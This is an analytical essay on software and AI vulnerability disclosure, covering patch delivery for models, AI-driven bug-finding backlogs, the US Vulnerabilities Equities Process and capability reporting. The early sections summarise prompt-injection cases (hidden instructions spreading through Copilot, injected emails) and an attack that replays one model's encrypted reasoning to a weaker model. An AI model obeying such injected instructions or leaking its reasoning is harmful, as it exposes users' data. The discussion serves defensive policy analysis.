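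When a developer updates a hosted model, everyone who uses that version gets the change at once. They don't have to install a new model or even know that there was a flaw, whereas some popular sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed two months after its patch was released.

Fast delivery only helps if the developer has a fix. Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions could spread from one Word document to another through its Copilot assistant. Willison notes that Microsoft had 144 days before the flaw became public, far longer than the usual 90, and still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

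Some customers also choose not to receive updates. Developers offer dated versions of their models, such as the gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 that Zverev and colleagues tested, because a business that has checked its product against one version may not want the model's behaviour to change. If the developer fixes a flaw by retraining, that business doesn't get the fix until it switches to the newer version. A filter outside the model can protect old versions too, if the developer applies it to them.

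An old version of a model can even put newer ones at risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers encrypted records of a model's reasoning, which the customer's program returns with its next request. Researchers found they could give a stronger model's record to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker one to reveal the reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack, and it still had a feature that Anthropic had removed from its 4.6 models. The researchers could no longer carry out the attacks after reporting them to the companies.

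People who run open-weight models have to download a fix and install it themselves, and nobody can recall the unprotected copies. A company that runs its own email assistant has a good reason to install the better version, but someone who downloaded a model because it refuses very little does not.

### Layers around an unreliable part

Engineers routinely build safe systems from parts that sometimes fail, and many people think the same approach will work for AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. Its example is an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, but the fourth prevented an explosion.

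The example also shows the main limitation of layered defenses, since a single accident disabled three mechanisms at once. If four layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through, but if the same attacks defeat all four, one in ten does. Ee and colleagues therefore ask for independent measures. A model's training, its input filter and its output filter may not be independent, because all three can rely on language models that misread the same disguised text. A rule that stops the agent from sending email doesn't depend on a language model, so it should add much more protection than another filter would.

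Layered defence seems convincing when permissions can keep the worst outcome small. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails containing prompt injections, and 1% of them work. If the agent can only write drafts, its owner has to delete ten strange drafts. If it can read the whole inbox and send messages, ten attackers may have copies of her private correspondence. I would be comfortable using only the first agent, even though the model is equally unreliable in both cases.

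The approach is harder to apply when an agent needs broad permissions to be useful. Rehberger recommends running programming agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted internet access and no passwords. This is good advice, but an agent in a sandbox can't release the finished program or repair a live website unless someone gives it access to systems outside the sandbox. David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

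Limiting a model's permissions gives much less protection against jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the harm comes from the text itself, and the user can keep that text after the developer closes the user's account. The developer can still combine training, filters and monitoring, but each has to recognise a dangerous request however the user phrases it.

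## When AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them

Most software vulnerabilities, unlike most jailbreaks, can be fixed completely, but somebody has to check each report, write the patch and release it. The customary 90-day disclosure deadline was based on the assumptions that reports would arrive slowly enough for people to do this and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Both were reasonable while finding a serious vulnerability took rare skill and a lot of time.

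Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. She adds that at this volume, negotiating with vendors, for example over whether a bug is really gone, is becoming unmanageable.

### Shorter secrets and faster exploits

An embargo can fail to keep a flaw secret, as happened with one in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties told the maintainers about the flaw within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended in October 2026. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) notes that AI helped with the published research on the flaw, but that there is no evidence the attackers used AI. Amazon, which saw the attempts, wasn't sure that any had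 worked on a real system. People noticed this case because it went wrong, so it is poor evidence of how often separate parties find the same flaw.

Linux's maintainers have responded more drastically than Google or Anthropic. According to Lbath and colleagues, they now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, presumably because they think anyone else with the same model could find it. But if attackers don't yet know of the bug, this policy gives up the maintainers' chance to fix it first. In the earlier illustration, publishing without a patch did far more harm than either alternative.

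Once a patch is out, users have to install it before attackers turn it into an exploit. Models can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, as the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues showed, but users take much longer to install one. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys warns that a company that patches once a month is now slower than disclosure.

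### From candidate to patch

The best-documented queue comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, because the company publishes a count for each stage. Its models first produce candidates, which may or may not be real vulnerabilities. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

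The May figures in the table come from Techzine and from Openwall (2026), which quotes Anthropic's dashboard as of 22 May. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Share of those confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
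| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Help Net Security notes that the firms' spring checks covered only candidates rated high or critical. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicate reports in November. The "confirmed" findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

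By 22 May, after about nine weeks, the project had led to 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or about 25 reports and 1.5 patches a day. These figures slightly understate the maintainers' pace, because they had had little time to deal with the latest reports. But between 22 May and 2 November, the totals still rose by about 21 reports and 3.2 patches a day. Although maintainers had doubled their pace, the number of reports without a patch had nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. At 3.2 patches a day, they would need almost four years to clear those, even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

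By November, all the reports from the first period were more than 160 days old. If all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them, or somewhat more if many were duplicates. By Project Zero's count, vendors fixed over 95% of its reports in time. Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Maintainers seem to fix the worst bugs first. Techzine reports that 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs (14%) had patches in May. If the two counts cover the same reports, only about 2% of the less severe bugs had patches.

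Many findings are also waiting to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, argues that other people, including attackers, will use AI tools to find many of these bugs while they wait to be fixed. If 4,000 bugs waited for a year, others would find about 220 of them at a rediscovery rate of 0.057 a year, or about 725 at a rate of 0.2. Fewer than 4,000 bugs may be waiting, but AI has probably raised the rediscovery rate.

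Anthropic may be able to measure how often other people rediscover the bugs it finds. For many of its findings, it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that it matches the one published earlier. If the company counted how often somebody else published a bug already on its list, it would have direct evidence of rediscovery, which is missing from the argument over disclosure deadlines.

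By November, well over a thousand reports must have passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company gave maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue high- and critical-severity bugs before it would publish them. The extension was sensible, because publishing hundreds of unfixed bugs at once would mostly hurt users, but it also shows that a deadline is hard to enforce when most maintainers miss it.

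### When a backlog grows without limit

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models vulnerabilities as work arriving in a queue. In a simplified version, a program contains U vulnerabilities that nobody has found. People find them at a rate of kλU a month, where λ reflects how hard they searched before AI and k is the factor by which AI speeds them up. A share θ of the findings is real and worth fixing, and maintainers can fix μ a month. While there is a backlog, B, it changes at the rate

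dB/dt = θkλU − μ

The backlog grows without limit if, on average over the long run, worthwhile reports arrive faster than maintainers fix them (θkλU > μ). If eight arrive each month and maintainers fix five, a backlog that starts at zero will reach 36 after a year and 72 after two.

But U changes too. Programmers add η new vulnerabilities a month, and another χ disappear unnoticed when programmers delete or rewrite old code, so

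dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

If U settles at a steady level, people must be finding η − χ vulnerabilities a month, however large k is. AI therefore can't make a backlog grow forever just by speeding up the search. Reports surge while the faster search drains the old stock of bugs, then fall back to the rate at which programmers add new ones. After that, the backlog keeps growing only if θ(η − χ) exceeds μ.

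Even a temporary surge in bug reports can create a backlog that lasts for years. Suppose an AI search finds 200 old bugs at once in a project that then gets three new reports a month and fixes five. The backlog shrinks by two a month, so the project will need more than eight years to clear it.

Faghani also assumes that people judge severity less well when they have too much to read, so urgent bugs wait behind trivial ones. He tests the model on 260 simulated computer systems, and his results don't entirely support his summary. He writes that in networks with a few central hubs, limiting how far an attack can spread may help more than fixing bugs faster. But in his simulation of such a network, doubling the capacity to fix bugs gave a risk score of 0.66, while limiting spread gave 0.83 and doing both gave 0.62. These numbers are less useful than his condition for when a backlog grows.

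The Glasswing figures can't show whether maintainers face a temporary surge or a permanent overload, because both would look much the same after seven months. The ages of the bugs are slightly more informative. In code that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old six to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. That fits a temporary surge as people find old bugs, but there is no sign that the supply of old bugs is running out, and the earlier studies disagreed about whether it ever does.

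### What the public records show

Lbath and colleagues also compared common predictions about AI with ten years of public records. There were 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October 2026 alone had 16,949, or about 550 a day. An administrator who spent one minute on each would need more than nine hours a day to decide which ones mattered to her company.

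Two thirds of the increase came from six organisations that issue records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, and the Linux kernel and Chrome projects. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The share also rose when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers constant, so a change in who issues the records doesn't explain the rise.

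Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder. These figures are a minimum, since 57% of the records name no finder and few of the others mention a tool. First-time finders' share of the credits fell every year to 51% in 2025, then rose to 70% in 2026. AI is the obvious explanation for the rise, though the records can't prove it.

The time vendors took to fix bugs hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, above the initiative's 120-day limit, but it included only 28 cases, so this could be the start of a slowdown or chance. Chrome's median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system, it was only 16–26 days.

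Attacks did not clearly speed up either. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited soon after publication, between 24% and 30% each year since 2022 were in the US government's catalogue by the day their CVE record appeared. Public exploit code came out slightly later than before, a median of five days after the record instead of one or two. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, but that was before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. For 2025, Mandiant estimates that the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

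Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times. Defenders may be handling more bugs at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI much, or not in ways that show up in the catalogue. Some attackers are preparing to use it. In November, Google found an exposed server with an attacker's system for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

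### Why fix times can stay steady while reports pile up

The steady fix times are compatible with Anthropic's growing backlog, partly because the median, like Mosk's figures for the Glasswing firms, covers only fixed bugs. Suppose a project gets 20 reports in a quarter and fixes ten of them, each in about 100 days. If it gets 200 reports the next quarter and again fixes ten in about 100 days each, the median stays the same, but 190 reports go unfixed instead of ten. The Zero Day Initiative sample also contained no advisories crediting an AI system.

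CVE records also miss much of the queue, because most appear only when a bug becomes public. Anthropic's 5,087 reports had led to 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub by November, and some bugs have both. Vulnerabilities in companies' own systems are even less visible. A flaw in a bank's private website, for example, usually gets no CVE number because nobody else runs that software. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, more than all the CVE records published in ten months.

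The larger difference is between organisations that fix their own code and projects that receive reports from strangers. CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while records issued by third parties rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues also found three vendors that shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code. A company that pays for the search can also pay for the repairs, and its programmers already know the code.

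The table gives their figures, with report counts rounded, for programmes that report bugs in other people's software. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes them crash, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. Big Sleep is a Google AI agent, and Patch the Planet is run by the security company Trail of Bits.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
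|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the project's normal workflow | 23,900 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | A few selected reports | 380 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | A few selected reports | 90 | 94% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,400 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,100 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by a firm | In bulk | 1,900 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,200 | 5% |

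The syzbot figures, which end in 2023, show that maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI was finding many bugs. AI has since made the problem much bigger. The way a report arrives may not determine whether maintainers fix the bug, because the programmes also differ in how severe and how recent their bugs are, and the reports that Anthropic sent directly may include false alarms.

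Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven and a half each. A paid team could handle that many easily, but if each report took eight hours, a volunteer with five spare hours a week would need 12 weeks to get through them, and would have no time for reports from anyone else.

### Maintainers' experience

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have received large numbers of both invalid and valid vulnerability reports. Lbath and colleagues cite posts by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who complained in July 2025 that most reports were invalid. Only about 5% of that year's reports turned out to be real. In January 2026 he announced the end of curl's bug bounty. By October he was describing many good reports, mostly of low or medium severity, and suggesting that the project handle minor vulnerabilities publicly.

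Accurate vulnerability reports are more useful than false ones, but they can also take more time. Suppose a maintainer gets 20 reports and needs half an hour to assess each one and eight hours to fix each real bug. She will spend 18 hours if 5% of the reports are real and 106 hours if 60% are. She spends the extra time on worthwhile fixes, but she may have less time for everything else the project needs.

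Assessing reports may be getting slower too. Google says the average report to its bounty programme is three times as long as it was in 2023, partly because AI agents now both find bugs and write the reports. Techzine reports some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. In its May update, Anthropic agreed that the bottleneck was people's capacity to assess, report and patch bugs.

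### Changing the deadline

Google and Anthropic have chosen shorter deadlines, partly because others may independently find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds that models can now help write fixes. Milenkovic calls vendors' objections to an immediate change fair, but says the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

Vendors warned Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet the new limit. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who thinks security teams are well past the point where they can simply patch faster.

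OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, though the company kept the right to publish when it thought the public interest required it. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix. Anthropic expected a similar increase but chose to set default deadlines.

The queueing model helps explain the disagreement. A deadline can increase μ at a company that has programmers to spare, and evidence from Arora and colleagues suggests that public pressure speeds vendors up. If volunteers are already fixing bugs as fast as their time allows, a shorter deadline only changes which bugs they fix first and how many become public unfixed. It would make sense to set short deadlines for large vendors and agree on a pace with small projects.

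Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, partly addresses this by allowing another 14 days for maintainers who are making progress.

### Reports with patches, and fewer at a time

Under its policy, Anthropic also promises to include a candidate patch where possible, label any AI-written patch as such, and help the maintainer improve it. Lbath and colleagues likewise want finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. Good patches should save maintainers time. According to the survey, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet and all the Linux fixes that one AI agent had adapted for older versions. But only 24% of Patch the Planet's reports had been fixed, so someone still has to review the patches.

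A bad patch can be worse than none, because users may think they are safe. Even before AI, one study found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not completely removed the vulnerability. In a benchmark test, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a system for its partners, were later undone. That is encouraging, but the figure may miss incomplete fixes, because programmers usually undo a fix when it breaks something, and an incomplete fix may not.

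Limiting bulk reporting can also protect maintainers. Anthropic says in its policy that it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report, although 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard were sent without an outside firm's check. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of those reports, and some maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

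Pacing reports gives maintainers some relief, but the bugs not yet reported stay unfixed, and other people can still find them. It helps most if the finder sends the severe ones first. Two bounty programmes now require proof with each report, which should cut false alarms, though nobody has measured the effect. Syed and Khan propose a stricter system in which independent organisations reproduce a flaw and a named person approves each disclosure. Their software correctly sorted 675 test cases, but they wrote those cases themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured how much of reviewers' time the system would take.

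### Paying for repairs

Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders and bounty programmes prioritise paying people to review reports and write patches over paying them to find more bugs. This need not cost much. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports took eight hours, 20 people could clear them in about a year. At $150,000 each, that would cost $3 million, less than the $4 million that Anthropic donated to open-source groups in April.

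Finding the right 20 people would be harder, because the bugs are spread over hundreds of projects and a newcomer can't safely change code she doesn't understand. Paying existing maintainers who want more hours would usually be better than hiring strangers to help them. The money would also have to continue if new reports kept arriving.

### Fewer bugs to find

Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most mistakes like the one behind Heartbleed. Lbath and colleagues grade 15 proposed remedies and consider the evidence strong only for memory-safe languages. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in these languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

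In Faghani's model, safer languages reduce η, the rate at which programmers add vulnerabilities. Deleting unneeded code increases χ, because the bugs in it disappear before anyone has to report them. Anthropic used an AI model to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely.

Neither change helps much with the current backlog. Android's results come mostly from new code, whereas many of the severe bugs now being found are at least ten years old. Lbath and colleagues found that language models had translated at most a few thousand lines at a time from C, the language of OpenSSL, into safe Rust. For larger programs, maintainers will have to keep fixing old bugs one at a time while they rewrite the most exposed parts.

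## What governments are told and what they keep secret

Unlike an open-source maintainer, a government may prefer that some bugs stay unfixed. If it learns of a new flaw in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer and protect its own citizens, or keep the flaw secret and use it to read foreign officials' messages. It can't do both for long, because the manufacturer sends the same patch to everybody, including those officials.

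### How the United States decides

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until the Heartbleed bug came to light in 2014. Bloomberg News then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. Officials denied this and revealed the process to support their claim that they would have disclosed such a serious flaw.

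Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) works. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other members, which include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. The members reconsider a withheld flaw every year, or immediately if they learn that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it.

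*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. Reviewers consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against how much intelligence the flaw could provide and whether another method would work as well. They also consider relations with companies and allies.

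Several of these questions correspond to terms in the earlier illustration, such as the rediscovery rate and the delay before users patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, doubts that officials can answer them reliably. She says even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices and cash machines contain a faulty piece of its code.

An agency can keep a flaw out of the review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, but it must tell the review's other members how many flaws it left out. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have.

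The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but it gave no counts until the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, including ten they had withheld in an earlier year. The appendix omits how many they kept secret. The other 29 disclosures would imply about three newly withheld vulnerabilities that year if agencies disclosed 90% of new submissions, or 29 if they disclosed half. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) describes an academic's estimate that the NSA's whole stockpile was probably in the dozens.

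The law also requires the appendix to state how many of the disclosed flaws are known to have been patched, according to the text published by GovInfo. The intelligence agencies say they don't collect this information. Without it, nobody can tell how much protection the disclosures provided. Reporting is the only part of the process that Congress has required by law, so a president can change the rest. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, says only the NSA reviewed its vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2013, and not in the way the charter required.

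### China's 48-hour rule

The VEP covers flaws that American agencies find, buy or receive. In China, a regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies that sell network products there to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. It also restricts publication before a patch exists and bars people from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

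The ministry seems to expect early reports from finders too. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry receiving vulnerability reports shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and that this probably reflected the first full year of China's reporting rule.

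This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, but weaker evidence of how they use them. Chinese groups might have used more zero-days anyway as they became more skilled. To show that spies exploit the reports, researchers would need cases in which a state group began using a flaw shortly after a vendor reported it to the ministry, but outsiders rarely know when the vendor reported it.

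In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving advance exploit demonstrations to security companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Chinese defenders therefore get less warning because of the suspicion that spies use these reports, even if no spy has ever used one.

### How AI changes the choice

Keeping a flaw secret gets riskier when many teams can cheaply search all of a program. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on AI and hacking, calls this change a move from "sparse" to "dense" sampling. It makes a yearly review too slow. At a rediscovery rate of 0.057 a year, the chance that somebody else finds a withheld flaw before the next review is about 6%, but at a rate of 2 a year it is 86%. The NSA could estimate the current rate by counting how many of its withheld flaws other people report. Publishing that number each year would reveal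 very little about any one flaw and would help settle an argument that has gone on since Rescorla's 2004 paper.

AI could also give the members far more to review. If an agency used a model to find 1,000 flaws in a year, and the members spent half an hour on each, the meetings would take more than 12 working weeks. The members could instead disclose every AI-found flaw automatically unless an agency objected within a few days. This would fit the existing default, though agencies that conduct attacks might object to many of the disclosures.

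A government might also value these flaws more. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, expects that a government wanting to attack others would keep such a capability secret so that people wouldn't look for the flaws. He describes Project Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own equities process. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, adds that disclosure is disappointing when the vendor is slow to fix the flaw, which is now common.

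American agencies have already used these models. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* says that NSA analysts were using Mythos to search classified US networks for flaws until the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw it in June. That work is defensive, but many of the same programs run on foreign networks. A bill that the House intelligence committee approved would pay for more access to such models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

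Reform of the VEP had made little progress by then. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a May bill, includes a section on reviewing AI security vulnerabilities under the VEP. The security company Rapid7 has also called for the process to be updated. The government put more effort into a new system for receiving reports.

### Gold Eagle

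In May, 35 members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director to plan for a surge of vulnerabilities discovered by AI (Office of Congressman Bob Latta, *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*). In an executive order of 2 June, the president told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, 2026).

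Gold Eagle is supposed to check reports, remove duplicates and help people fix the most dangerous flaws first. It discloses flaws through VINCE, a system that CERT/CC's parent institute runs. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, noted that participation is voluntary and doesn't replace companies' existing disclosure programmes. It also warned that the law protecting companies that share security information with the government was due to expire on 30 September.

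Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch liked the idea of telling operators which patches mattered most, but doubted much of the rest. Moussouris said CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expected people who find flaws to keep reporting them to vendors first. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves, who would otherwise have to break into many separate projects to get them. The theft that led to EternalBlue's release shows that even an intelligence agency can lose such a collection.

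The NSA is a member of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and the order doesn't forbid the agency from using the reports to spy. Americans who criticize China's rule have reason to be uncomfortable with this too. Unlike under China's rule, though, reporting is voluntary, so a finder who distrusts the NSA can tell only the vendor.

### Reporting an ability instead of a flaw

Gold Eagle handles the vulnerabilities that models find. A government might also want to hear about the model itself, before anyone uses it for an attack. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software procedure for this purpose after interviewing 66 experts. Their process has four steps:

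1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder may be the developer, a hired tester, a government institute or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably inside the government, which sorts the reports and passes on the serious ones.
3. Agencies responsible for that kind of risk check the finding and bring in others who can help, such as software companies or firms that make DNA to order.
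4. These defenders respond before the ability becomes widely known. They might restrict the model, protect its weights, or use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The process gains time only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues give an example in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model can break into power stations and other essential systems. Government agencies use the model to find the flaws and have them patched. When a hostile country has a similar model a year later, it achieves very little with it because those flaws have been fixed.

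For a harder test, suppose a slightly different model can turn 60 of 100 recent patches into working exploits, whereas the developer's previous model managed five. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the test and asks the developer to delay the release. The process works well up to this point, but vendors have already patched all 100 flaws, so the defenders have nothing left to report.

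The remaining danger comes from the time users take to install patches. Suppose they take 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, users are exposed for 30 days, but if attackers need only one day, users are exposed for 59. To get back to 30 days of exposure, users would have to install patches in 31 days, nearly twice as fast as before. Hospitals and utilities can't all do that just because a coordinator warns them. They may also have much less than a year to prepare, because recent open-weight models have matched closed ones on cyber tests after roughly four to eight months.

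### What counts as a fix

A software vulnerability report closes when the vendor has fixed the flaw. An AI developer could try to remove a model's ability to write exploits, but this would probably also make the model worse at ordinary programming, because checking a patch takes much of the same knowledge. Safeguards would only restrict who can use the ability, and they wouldn't affect another company's model that has it.

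The coordinator therefore needs a different test for when to close a capability report. For the patch-exploiting model, the coordinator might keep the report open until most essential services install urgent updates within a month. This goal is measurable, but meeting it depends on thousands of organisations that never saw the report.

Deciding what finders should report is also hard. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If the threshold is too low, the coordinator could get more reports than it can handle, as open-source maintainers have. The June order tasks the NSA's director with using classified tests to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies, but an independent researcher has no public threshold to compare her result with.

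Reporting can also be risky for the finder. Companies worry that the government will leak their secrets. A tester might commit a crime by confirming a result, for example by making a controlled substance that a model designed. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found no whistleblower protection for AI companies' employees, though California has since given them some.

### What stops a government from using what it learns

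The VEP's decisions have some force because an agency that votes to disclose a software flaw can't expect to keep using it. But a government can disclose an AI capability and still use it. For example, it could warn every hospital about a model that writes exploits while using the same model for attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could credibly signal that they don't intend to turn a capability into a weapon. They compare this to the reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange about their advanced laboratories. But this is one of many possible responses they list, and the process works the same way without it. An inspector can at least visit a laboratory, whereas a copy of a model on a classified computer looks the same whether analysts use it for defence or attack.

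Under the June order, developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. An agency could use that time to find flaws in a browser before the browser's maker had the model. The order mentions conditions on use and nondisclosure but doesn't specify them, and it doesn't address what happens to the flaws that officials find.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process should cover flaws that officials find with a developer's model, because it applies to vulnerabilities that the government newly discovers. But it exempts those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, and lawyers might try to extend that exemption to an access agreement with a developer. A developer could close this gap by making access conditional on prompt disclosure of every such flaw to vendors. Keeping the coordinator separate from agencies that carry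 out attacks would also help, though the coordinator would then need its own experts. Neither measure would prevent secret misuse, but both would make it a clear breach of the rules.

### Reporting duties in force

Most of the reports that legislators require are due after something has gone wrong. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, while the other rules in the table cover the most capable AI models.

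| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | The EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a remedy is available |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for major disruption of essential services, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
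| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A similar kind of incident | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines are in the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign.

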